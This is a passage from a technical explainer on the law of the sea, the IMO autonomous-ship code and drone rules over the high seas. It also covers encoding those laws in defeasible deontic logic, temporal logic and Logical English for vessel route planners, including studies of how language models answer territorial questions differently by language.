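Supporters of the American reading point out that the right appears among the rules for all ships, and that the convention does not make it conditional on notice. States on the other side rely on the coastal state's right to protect its security. During the negotiations, some of them proposed adding security to the subjects on which a coastal state may make laws for passing ships. They withdrew the proposal but stated that doing so did not affect their existing right to protect themselves, so both sides can cite the episode.

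Whether a national law covers an uncrewed naval craft depends on the law's exact wording. Such a craft may fall outside the convention's definition of a warship, but China's rule would probably still apply because that rule depends on military purpose. It is less certain that India's rule would apply, since an underwater vehicle might have to qualify as a warship first. A rule base that records only "warships need permission" would miss this difference.

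### Military surveys in another state's EEZ

In the EEZ, the main dispute is about collecting data. Foreign researchers need the coastal state's consent for marine scientific research there, but the convention does not define such research. The United States distinguishes it from military surveys and from hydrographic surveys, which measure depth and other features for navigation. It holds that every state is free to conduct both kinds of survey in the EEZ. The convention's wording gives this view some support, because the rules for the territorial sea mention surveys alongside research, while the rules for the EEZ mention only research.

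China requires approval for foreign surveys in all waters under its jurisdiction, including its EEZ. It argues that foreign states must have due regard for the coastal state's rights and use the sea for peaceful purposes, and that military data gathering can breach both duties. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, a US surveillance ship towing sonar about 75 miles south of China's Hainan Island. China said the ship had needed its permission, which the United States disputed.

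Fletcher and colleagues take a narrower view of due regard than China does. They say an uncrewed craft can carry out military surveillance in a foreign EEZ if the surveillance has little or no effect on the coastal state's economic and environmental rights, and that any effect has to be balanced against those rights. They also note that the convention does not define due regard and that tribunals decide what it requires case by case, so a programmer can't turn it into a fixed threshold.

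States also disagree about military exercises in the EEZ. When Brazil and India ratified the convention, they declared that foreign states need the coastal state's consent to hold exercises in its EEZ. The United States does not accept this. In April 2021, the US Navy announced that one of its destroyers had sailed through India's EEZ without requesting consent, to challenge India's requirement.

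| Zone | Activity | States that require notice or consent | States that reject the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Passage of a warship | China (approval), India (notice) | United States; Soviet Union in the 1989 joint interpretation |
| EEZ | Military survey | China (approval) | United States |
| EEZ | Military exercise | Brazil, India (consent) | United States |

These interpretations depend on why someone is collecting the data, which the vessel's software cannot determine from its instruments. A temperature profile looks the same whether a university wants it for a climate model or a navy wants it to predict how sonar will travel. The operator therefore has to enter the purpose before departure. The coastal state may not believe the entry, and its officials will have no crew to question.

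### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global rules for autonomous surface ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships under the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. SOLAS counts every ship that is not a passenger ship as a cargo ship, so the code can cover a commercial survey vessel. The usual threshold is 500 gross tonnage, but governments are invited to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not settle the status of a naval glider even if it covered underwater craft.

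Under the code, each ship needs an operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and the places and conditions in which it can operate safely. If the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that the designers have defined and tested. The code also calls for a risk assessment, secure communications and a safety certificate from the flag state. A ship controlled from shore needs a certified remote operations centre.

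Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether software or a remote operator is steering. The master may work from the remote centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at any moment. This only partly answers Fletcher and colleagues' question of who the master of an uncrewed ship is, because the code is voluntary and covers only some ships.

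A navigation system that receives a voyage plan should not be able to use or change it without the master's approval. In the running example, the software could work out that the 180 km route had become the better choice, but a person would have to approve the change. The designers need to decide what the vessel does if the satellite link is down when it needs that approval.

Under the code, the fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Stopping to wait is an obvious fallback, but it raises a further legal problem in a foreign territorial sea, where innocent passage must be continuous and expeditious. A ship may stop there only as part of ordinary navigation, in distress, because of events beyond its control, or to help others. A lost link might count as distress, but there is no settled rule on this. A vessel that loses contact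 might have a stronger legal position if it continued slowly along its approved route, provided it was safe to do so.

### What the code leaves to coastal states

The code deals mainly with the ship, its operator and its flag state. Its preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to international law, including the law of the sea convention. The resolution adopting it urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply, together with "any additional measures necessary" for safe operation within their jurisdictions. Neither passage specifies what a coastal state may demand of a foreign autonomous ship in each zone.

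IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that, before the code was adopted, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Some participants were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for ships on trial. The adopted text gives this task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. A certificate for trials in foreign waters would not by itself give the ship the right to enter them.

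Under article 21 of the law of the sea convention, a coastal state may apply standards for design, construction, crewing or equipment to foreign ships in innocent passage only if those standards give effect to generally accepted international rules. A coastal state could argue that these rules still assume a crew, so it can insist on one. A flag state could reply that the new code shows how an uncrewed ship can be equally safe. This reply will be stronger if the code becomes mandatory. Article 21 does not limit a state's power over its internal waters and ports, where it can generally refuse entry.

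Working from an advanced draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that it gives more attention to risks to a ship's systems than to risks those systems create for others. An autonomous ship's sensors might unintentionally gather information about a coastal state, which could then say that the passage was no longer innocent. The convention offers a partial defence, since its specific rule on intelligence covers acts "aimed at" collecting information that harms the state's security. But its ban on survey activities has no such wording, and a ship that maps the seabed to avoid it may produce something close to a survey.

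The code also requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including its automated decisions, and operators should keep them for at least 30 days. The logs could help an operator prove that the survey instruments were off, but the ship also leaves with a detailed record of its surroundings, which may be what the coastal state objects to. A boundary dispute can reach a court years later, so operators should probably keep the logs for longer than 30 days.

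The voluntary code is meant to lead to a mandatory one. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting the mandatory code and 1 January 2032 as the date it enters into force. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026. Its tasks include a framework for the trial period, in which states will report their experience with the voluntary code. The committee has already been asked to consider the effects on coastal and archipelagic states during that period.

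### Stopping a ship with nobody aboard

A patrol that stops a ship usually relies on the people aboard to answer the radio, slow down, lower a ladder and hand over the papers. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, argue that the law of the sea assumes throughout that these people are physically present. Their study covers only civilian ships. A coastal state keeps its legal powers over remotely controlled and fully autonomous ships without crews, but those powers are much harder to use.

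If a passage is not innocent, the coastal state may stop the ship, inspect it, order it out or take it into port. A ship that commits a lesser breach, such as ignoring a local traffic lane, usually keeps its right of passage, and the state may only be able to require it to comply. In both cases, someone has to respond to the order. If the ship has no crew, the state's patrol must contact the remote operations centre, which may be in another country, and ask its staff to cooperate. If they refuse, the patrol can try to take the ship by force, but may damage it.

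Arresting a person is harder still. The convention's rules on crimes aboard a passing ship target the suspect, who may be at a desk on another continent, beyond the reach of the coastal state's officers, even though the conduct has effects in its waters. Civil claims are easier in one respect, because a state can sometimes arrest the ship itself for debts or liabilities from its voyage through the state's waters. Pollution may be the worst case in practice because, although a coastal state can detain a ship for a serious spill, closing a leaking valve often requires someone on board.

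Article 111 of the convention lets a coastal state pursue a foreign ship onto the high seas if the pursuit begins in a zone where the ship broke the state's laws and continues without interruption. The patrol must first give a visual or sound signal to stop, from a distance at which the foreign ship can see or hear it. It is unclear whether an uncrewed ship "sees" a flashing light if nobody is watching its camera feed. A cautious designer would fit the vessel with equipment that detects such signals and passes them to the master. Otherwise, the operator may end up arguing that the pursuit was unlawful because its own ship could not detect the signal, and a court may have little sympathy for that argument.

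A flag state must exercise effective control over its ships, which is difficult if the people who steer them work in a shore centre in another country. The country that hosts the centre could also claim jurisdiction, because the operators make their decisions there. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* left concerns about flag-state oversight to be considered as the technology develops and such cases arise. Stępień and Rivera León fear that some registries will attract substandard autonomous ships by setting lax requirements.

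One remedy they suggest is for treaties to treat shore staff as if they were present in the coastal state's waters, with duties to extradite them or assist the investigation. Another is to give jurisdiction to whichever state is best placed to enforce the rules. This would make enforcement more practical, but it would weaken the link between territory and police power that protects smaller states from larger ones. States that dispute a boundary could also disagree about which of them is best placed to enforce the rules.

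Until such rules exist, the vessel needs its own procedure for a stop order. Anyone with a transmitter can hijack a vessel that obeys every radio message claiming to come from a coast guard, but a lawful patrol may treat the vessel as fleeing if it obeys none. A reasonable design would slow the vessel when it is safe to do so, forward the order to the master and tell the caller how to reach the operations centre.

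### The survey vessel's legal record

The lawyer can now add the legal requirements to the records for A and B on the 40 km contested stretch. If the vessel switched off its survey instruments, A's permit rule might no longer apply, but A would still have to accept that the vessel was only passing through. Switching them off would not affect B's reporting rule.

What A and B can require also depends on the type of zone. In a territorial sea, A could legally require a permit for any survey. In an EEZ, its power is clear for resource surveys and scientific research but disputed for other surveys, so the record must include the purpose of the work. B's reporting rule is easier to defend in a territorial sea than in an EEZ, where a coastal state has no general power to make every passing ship report. States can propose mandatory reporting systems to IMO, which adopted resolutions on such systems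 for the Adriatic and for the Sound between Denmark and Sweden at its May 2026 session. The rule base should show whether B's rule has IMO's backing or rests on B's law alone.

The lawyer must also record the vessel's flag, its commercial ownership, whether A and B each accept it as a ship, and the name of the master on duty. A separate entry should mark which legal points are disputed. Without it, the software will treat one side's reading as settled law.

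### Drones over the high seas

Civil drones can face more legal obstacles once they leave national airspace, even though overflight is free there.

In Autonomy Global's *The Invisible Legal Wall Blocking Drone Operations Over the High Seas* (2026), two former lawyers for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explain that flights beyond 12 nautical miles come under rules made through the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. For international navigation, the convention requires a certificate of airworthiness and licences for the crew. These rules were written for aircraft with a pilot aboard, paper documents and voice radio. According to the lawyers, the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees the convention, believe the rules give states no practical way to authorize most civil drone flights over the high seas.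 The FAA can waive some of its own rules, but not US treaty obligations.

The gap affects flights that look domestic. A delivery drone flying between two Hawaiian islands may cross a strip of international airspace on the way. The convention's rules for civil aircraft do not apply to military drones. When states make rules for their military aircraft, they need only have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft.

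Some people in the industry dispute the regulators' reading, arguing that a flight which leaves US airspace and returns without crossing another country is not international navigation, so the rules of the air apply to it but the certificate requirements do not. Courtney Freeman, one of the two lawyers, called this argument colourable but said that lawyers at ICAO and the FAA disagree. The argument defines international navigation as flight over more than one state's territory. The convention gives that definition to a different term, "international air service", which weakens the argument but does not refute it. Past practice gives the argument some support. An attendee from the manufacturer General Atomics said that the company had routinely flown remotely piloted aircraft over the high seas until the FAA raised concerns in the early 2020s.

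In September 2025, a commission at ICAO's assembly supported an interim framework, ideally in place by the end of 2026. A delegate with eight years' experience on ICAO's drone panel expected formal guidance only in 2027 or 2028, and operations in 2029 or 2030. Until then, a route planner for a civil drone should keep it inside the 12-mile line unless the operator has on file a separate legal basis for flying in the international airspace beyond.

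## Turning legal texts into rules a machine can apply

The lawyer's record of what A and B require is in ordinary language, which a route planner cannot use directly. Developers can restate the rules in a formal logic, or they can give the legal text to a language model and ask it what the law requires. A person can check every step of the reasoning in a formal logic, but someone has to decide in advance what each legal term covers. A language model handles vague wording better, but its answers about disputed territory can change depending on which language the question is asked in.

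### The parts of defeasible deontic logic

Legal rules usually have exceptions, which may be in a different section or statute. Laws also specify what people must do after breaking a rule. Ordinary if-then code handles both badly, because the programmer has to write each exception into every rule it affects, and a program that assumes compliance has no instructions for a vessel that has already broken a rule.

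Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language designed for such rules. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a conclusion. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) set out one version in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), who tried the logic on a simulated robot arm, describe a recent version in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. An encoded law has these parts:

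- **Facts** are statements that the system takes as true, such as "the vessel is surveying".
- **Strict rules**, written with →, have conclusions that always follow from their conditions.
- **Defeasible rules**, written with ⇒, have conclusions that hold unless a stronger applicable rule overrides them.
- **Operators** mark a conclusion as an obligation (O), a permission (P) or a prohibition (F). A prohibition on surveying is the same as an obligation not to survey, written O ¬survey.
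- **The priority relation**, written >, ranks rules that conflict. If r2 > r1 and both apply, r2 wins.
- **Repair duties** follow the sign ⊗. In "a ⊗ b", the duty is a, and b becomes a duty if someone breaks a.

Governatori and colleagues illustrate these parts with an Australian law that forbids credit business without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units. They encode the prohibition with the penalty as its repair duty, add a permission for licence holders, and give the permission priority over the prohibition.

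A's permit law has the same structure. Suppose that it also orders a vessel that surveys unlawfully to leave A's zone. The rule base for the contested stretch would then look like this:

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | contested → zoneA | The contested water lies within A's claim |
| S2 | contested → zoneB | The contested water lies within B's claim |
| A1 | zoneA ⇒ O ¬survey ⊗ leaveA | A forbids survey work in its zone, and a vessel that surveys anyway must leave |
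| A2 | zoneA, permitA ⇒ P survey | A vessel with A's permit may survey |
| B1 | zoneB ⇒ O report | Every vessel must report to B's coast guard |

The programmer also enters the priority A2 > A1 so that the software treats the permit as an exception to the prohibition.

### Deriving a duty to leave

Suppose the vessel is in the contested water with its survey instruments running and no permit from A. The facts are `contested` and `survey`. The reasoning engine, which is the program that applies the rules, proceeds as follows:

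1. S1 and the fact `contested` give `zoneA`.
2. The condition of A1 now holds, so A1 supports a duty not to survey.
3. The engine searches for rules that support the opposite conclusion. The only candidate is A2, which requires `permitA`. That is not among the facts, so the engine discards A2.
4. Nothing opposes A1, and the engine concludes O ¬survey.
5. The facts include `survey`, so the vessel has broken this duty, and the part of A1 after ⊗ takes effect.
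6. No rule opposes leaving. The engine concludes O leaveA, which means that the vessel must leave A's zone.

If the operator had obtained A's permit, A2 would apply at step 3 and override A1. The engine would then derive P survey, and no duty to leave would arise. B1 applies either way, so the vessel must report to B's coast guard.

A simpler system might stop at step 5, because its only instruction was not to survey. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) explains that a repair duty should hold even after someone has broken the main duty. In the usual example, nobody may kill, but someone who does kill ought to do it gently.

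Under Governatori and colleagues' definitions, a repair duty takes effect if the facts show a breach or merely fail to show compliance. A vessel with its instruments switched off therefore needs the explicit fact `¬survey`. If the instrument log doesn't supply it, the engine will conclude that the vessel must leave A's zone because of a survey that never happened.

Writing the duty to leave as part of A1 also affects what counts as compliance. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. If these duties form one chain, a customer who finally pays with 10% interest has complied with the contract, but if they are three separate rules, the customer has broken two of them. Under A1, a vessel that surveys unlawfully and then leaves counts as compliant, though to a lower degree. A's prosecutors may disagree,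 and if A treats the survey as an offence whatever happens afterwards, the programmer should make the duty to leave a separate rule.

### When no rule wins

Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of permission. A strong permission comes from a rule that expressly allows something, as A2 does. A weak permission exists whenever the engine cannot prove a prohibition. In their example, one rule forbids vehicles from entering a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, but nobody has specified which rule is stronger. The engine therefore cannot prove either duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

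This result is risky for a vessel in disputed waters. Suppose A forbade vessels to report to B's coast guard. A's new rule would conflict with B1, and because the rule base contains no priority between the two states' laws, the engine would prove neither the duty to report nor the duty not to. A planner that allows everything not forbidden would then behave as if neither state had a rule on reporting. Developers should make the engine flag an unresolved conflict instead of treating it as permission. The choice rule has to determine which state's law prevails, and the priority relation can then store the result.

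### Deadlines and temporal logic

The rules above do not represent time. Suppose B also ordered vessels to leave if they had not reported, and the programmer wrote this as a repair duty after B1. B presumably means to give vessels some time to report, but the engine would derive the duty to leave as soon as a vessel entered B's zone, because the facts would not yet include a report.

Temporal logic works well for rules with time limits. Its formulas state what must hold at every moment, at some later moment, or within a set period. If B allows 30 minutes for reporting, the rule becomes "whenever the vessel enters B's zone, it reports within 30 minutes." Software can test a planned or completed voyage against this formula. The method is common in work on self-driving cars. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025)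 cites temporal-logic versions of German rules on safe distances and overtaking.

One variant, signal temporal logic, also measures how well a route complies. Suppose the operator wants the vessel to always stay at least 500 metres outside A's zone. A route's score is its smallest distance from the zone, in metres, minus 500. A route whose closest point is 800 metres from the zone scores +300, and one whose closest point is 450 metres away scores −50. A planner can use these scores to prefer the route with more room for error.

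Exceptions are harder to express in temporal logic. A's permit law could be written as "always, if the vessel is surveying in A's zone, it has A's permit." If A later exempts emergency depth measurements, the programmer has to rewrite the formula, whereas in defeasible logic adding a higher-priority rule would be enough. With dozens of exceptions from several statutes, a lawyer would struggle to match the formula to the text. An "always" formula also gives no guidance after a breach, because once the vessel has surveyed without a permit, the formula is false for the whole voyage, whatever the vessel does next. The programmer can add a separate formula requiring the vessel to leave, but basic temporal logic has no operator to mark this as a repair duty.

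### Rules that lawyers can read

Few lawyers can read either notation, so the people best placed to find a legal mistake may be unable to check the code. Logical English addresses this by using restricted English sentences that software translates into Prolog, an established programming language for logic. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, used it to encode rules on junctions from the UK Highway Code. A's permit rule could look like this:

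> a vessel can survey in a zone
> if the vessel is in the zone
> and the zone is claimed by A
> and the vessel has a permit from A.

In Sartor and colleagues' encoding, "can" means "has permission to". A vehicle queries the rules before it acts, and the system can return the answer in English with every step that led to it. In their simulation, separate monitoring programs record possible violations, and other programs then determine whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception.

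Logical English can mislead readers because its sentences look like ordinary English but follow Prolog's logic. Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. This is harmless if nobody has entered a permit, since the vessel will not survey. But suppose a programmer writes that a vessel can survey if it is not the case that the zone has a restriction. If nobody has entered A's survey law, Prolog will find no restriction and permit the survey. Logical English also lacks a built-in priority relation like the one between A2 and A1, so the programmer has to write further rules to rank conflicting ones.

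### Where translation fails

All these languages need definite terms, which the law often lacks. Lawyers call a term open-textured if its wording leaves some cases undecided. Sartor and colleagues found such terms even in the Highway Code, where drivers "should" do some things and must "take extra care" in some situations. Human drivers know roughly what these terms mean, but a program needs additional rules to apply them.

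"Innocent" is harder to encode. A programmer can encode many of the non-innocent activities listed in the law of the sea convention, but the list ends with any other activity that has no direct bearing on passage, and no fixed set of sensor readings can define that. The convention doesn't define "research", so that term is no easier to encode.

The rules in the running example use the fact `survey` but never define it, and much depends on what it covers. If a programmer decides that all depth measurement is surveying, including soundings taken only to avoid running aground, the engine will apply that decision consistently, even if A's officials would find it absurd. A better approach is to list the instruments and purposes that count, have a lawyer approve the list, and add the value "unclear" for cases that the master should decide.

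Exceptions that a statute leaves out cause a different kind of error. A's law may not mention emergencies because its drafters assumed that nobody would prosecute a ship for measuring depth while drifting towards a reef. Sometimes the exception is in another text, as with the convention's allowance for ships in distress, and a programmer who encodes only the coastal state's statute will miss it. Defeasible logic makes a missing exception easy to add but does not help the programmer find it.

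Even a clear sentence can have several faithful encodings. "In A's zone" could refer to the vessel's satellite antenna, any part of its hull, or the sonar cable it tows 300 metres behind. Waldner and colleagues had the same problem with a rule against entering a grid square, which could apply to an object's centre or its whole outline.

Experts also disagree about the rules themselves. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Developers should therefore agree on a vocabulary before anyone writes a rule, though a rule base for A's law would still partly reflect who wrote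 it.

Horner and colleagues point out that, strictly, only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and only of provisions that come up in a case. Court interpretations help less than usual in contested water, because A's courts and B's courts could read "research" in the convention differently, and neither reading would bind the other state. The rule base should therefore record whose interpretation each definition follows.

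### Language models as drafters

Encoding law by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and may burn out. They tested whether language models could write the first draft, using part of an Australian code on how telephone companies must handle complaints. They gave the models short passages, step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, then compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written.

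OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule in meaning. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on other parts of the code also matched 36 but wrote only 45 rules, so fewer of its rules were wrong or superfluous. The scoring was somewhat harsh because it penalized models for correct rules that the experts left out. In every experiment, the models correctly labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

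The mistakes were mostly wrong conditions and omissions. Some models joined conditions with "and" where the text meant "or", or invented conditions. One passage allowed a company to close a complaint only if the customer agreed or the company had followed certain other clauses. A model included the permissions but omitted the general prohibition on closing complaints. The same mistake with A's law would produce A2 without A1, and the engine would find no rule against an unlicensed survey. Models also created a term for "complied with clause (c)" but never connected it to the rules they had written for clause (c). This would be a serious problem in maritime law, where statutes often refer to each other and to treaties.

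The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But better models will not resolve expert disagreement, because there may be no single correct encoding.

Drone operators can use a similar method for their own instructions. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate an operator's plain-language request into a logic program. A separate reasoner then calculated how likely a drone was to satisfy the program at each position. The operator can inspect the program before take-off and catch mistranslations.

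### Looking up the law on the way

A language model can also interpret the law during operation. Manas and colleagues describe a driving system by Cai and colleagues in which one module finds the traffic rules that apply to the scene and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model infers that the car should stop. The system also separates binding law from advice and explains its decision in words. A survey vessel could use the same method to look up A's permit law as it nears A's zone, so no one would have to encode the law beforehand.

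In disputed areas, the answer depends on which documents the system retrieves. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) presents a dataset for studying this. It pairs questions about disputed territories with Wikipedia passages in several languages and labels each passage for relevance and for the territorial viewpoint it supports. For Ceuta, which Spain controls and Morocco claims, the passages come from the English, Arabic and Spanish editions. A vessel's legal library needs similar labels, or the model may treat a statement by B's foreign ministry as a neutral description of the law.

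Making a model compare conflicting retrieved passages before it answers seems to help. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), this raised GPT-4o's scores on two measures of agreement by 15% and 19.6% over ordinary retrieval. Both measures, however, counted an answer as correct if it named the country that controls the territory, whether or not that country holds legal title.

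### Does the answer depend on the language?

The questions in that experiment came from BorderLines, a dataset that Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) introduced in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list, leaving out disputes over water. For each territory, they wrote a multiple-choice question asking which claimant it belongs to, then translated the question into the claimants' languages. This produced 726 questions in 49 languages, including English versions for comparison. The list named a single country in control of 161 of the territories.

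To measure bias, Li and colleagues compared how often a model named the controlling country when asked in that country's language and when asked in a rival claimant's language. The bias score is the difference between the two percentages, divided by the second, so an unbiased model would score zero. GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in rivals' languages, for a score of (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2, or about 22%.

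Instructions changed the result considerably:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Controller's language | Rivals' languages | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely claimant | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian when asked about Crimea with the basic instruction. When told to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. But for the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and Syria claims, its Hebrew and Arabic answers matched under the basic instruction and differed under the peacekeeper one. Its answers were also less consistent for territories without a clear controller, where a vessel would most need consistency.

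BorderLines has a weakness as a test of legal reading because its questions require choosing one claimant. In the running example, the best answer would be that A and B both claim the water and B patrols it, but the BorderLines format doesn't allow that answer. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

Newer models still vary, though not always in the same way. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 political issues. For seven issues between countries with different languages, the researchers asked in both languages, and the models reversed their positions in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. GPT-5 was steadier than most, changing its position with the language on 3 of the 18 translated issues.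 Many of the questions pushed the models to name a side.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Taiwan has its own government, and the People's Republic of China claims the island as part of its territory. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, passed an answer only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages. Ko reports language bias in the other 15 models, but this count seems too high because two of them scored the same in both languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored nine out of ten, and Qwen3 Max scored zero.

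The largest of these language tests, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), used three more recent models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, including some on the claims to Crimea, in 112 languages. Scores could range from −100, for full agreement with only the pro-Ukrainian statements, to +100, for full agreement with only the pro-Russian ones. The average score favoured the Ukrainian side in every language, but much more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) than in Russian (−45.0).

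Models may also do better when they aren't forced to choose one claimant. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports on 75,896 answers from eleven models about disputed credit, not territory. Only 4.6% of the answers presented one claimant's case as settled fact and left out all rival claims. The language of the question still affected which claim the model emphasized. If the same holds for borders, a current model would usually tell an operator that A and B both claim the water, but its summary might emphasize A's claim in A's language and B's in B's.

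These studies can't be read as a single trend because they use different questions and different definitions of a good answer. They still give developers enough reason to test a model in every claimant's language before relying on it.

### Does the answer depend on the country?

Changing the country's name may be a more relevant test for legal work than changing the language. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) pairs of legal scenarios that were identical except that the two countries swapped roles. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Another model compared the two answers and scored their differences from 0 to 15.

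All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Part of it came from refusals to engage. In 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for one country but accepted it for the other. Rewording the prompts without swapping the countries also changed the answers substantially, so the choice of country explains only part of the unevenness. The tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set low, and only 3 of the 61 scenario templates concerned maritime law, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to a stronger model reading a permit statute.

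As a simple precaution, a developer can replace the names of the real countries with "State A" and "State B" before the model interprets a rule, and restore them afterwards. This will not work for every question, since the answer may depend on which country's court decisions apply, and a well-known dispute may be recognizable without the names.

### Auditable rules or flexible reading

The main advantage of a rule base is that people can find and correct its mistakes. Waldner and colleagues' system logs the rule behind each decision, the facts that triggered it and the verdict. If the survey vessel leaves A's zone without good reason, an investigator can see that A1 applied and that the instrument log did not supply `¬survey`. The engineers can then fix the log. Each legal decision in that system took about 17 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

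An audit trail shows that the engine applied A1 correctly, but not that A1 is a correct reading of A's law. A rule base can be consistently wrong, and its orderly logs may make people trust it more than they should.

A language model can handle situations that the drafters of a rule base did not foresee, such as an unfamiliar legal instrument or an unusually worded notice. It can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. If the answer is wrong, engineers have no single rule to correct. They can change the instructions or retrain the model, but then they have to check that its other answers have not changed.

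It is sensible to use the model mainly before departure and the rule base at sea. The model can draft rules from A's and B's statutes in the original languages, and lawyers from each state can correct them. Developers should then run test cases, including one where the vessel has no permit and one where facts are missing. During the voyage, the engine applies the approved rules, and the model handles only questions they don't cover. Software can put each of these questions to the model in A's language, B's language and English, and refer it to the master if the answers differ. If the master can't be reached, the vessel can follow the stricter reading where that is safe, for example by switching off an instrument that might count as survey equipment.

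## Planning a route under legal rules

After the reasoning engine determines what the law requires, the planner uses the result to plot a course. It can treat a rule as a hard constraint, as a penalty to weigh against distance, or as one entry in a ranking of rules. All three approaches give the same route on many voyages, but they differ when obeying the law requires a much longer route or when no lawful route exists.

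### From a legal conclusion to a change of course

A route planner typically generates many candidate plans, predicts where each step would take the vehicle, and keeps the best-scoring plan that reaches the goal. A prohibition affects individual steps. If the engine has derived a ban on surveying in A's zone, the planner flags every leg on which the vessel would cross the zone with its instruments running. A permit from A removes the flags. An obligation may change the goal instead. In the robot system that Waldner and colleagues built, a duty to leave a forbidden area replaces the robot's destination with the nearest permitted one. B's reporting duty would add a radio message to the plan without changing the route.

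The law rarely specifies what a planner should do with a flagged step, so the designers have to decide. In the formulas below, τ is a candidate plan, J(τ) is its score on the task (lower is better) and V(τ) is the amount of violation, both in kilometres.

| Treatment | What the planner computes |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The smallest J(τ) among plans with V(τ) = 0 |
| Priced violation | The smallest J(τ) + λV(τ), where λ is the penalty per unit of violation |
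| Ranked rules | The plan with the smallest V₁(τ); among ties, the smallest V₂(τ), and so on, with J(τ) last |

In the running example, assume that the vessel surveys throughout the voyage, has no permit from A, and acts on A's law. On the direct route, it would then breach that law for all 40 km through the contested water. The direct route has J = 100 and V = 40, and the detour has J = 180 and V = 0.

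### Removing forbidden steps

With a hard constraint, the planner discards the direct route before comparing distances. The vessel takes the 180 km detour, and would take it even if it were 1,000 km long.

An operator can state this policy in one sentence and test whether the software follows it. Designers of self-driving cars use the same method. Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for the scene and removes any manoeuvre that would break them, such as overtaking when the car detects a no-passing zone. Many systems also check the finished plan and reject it if it breaks a rule.

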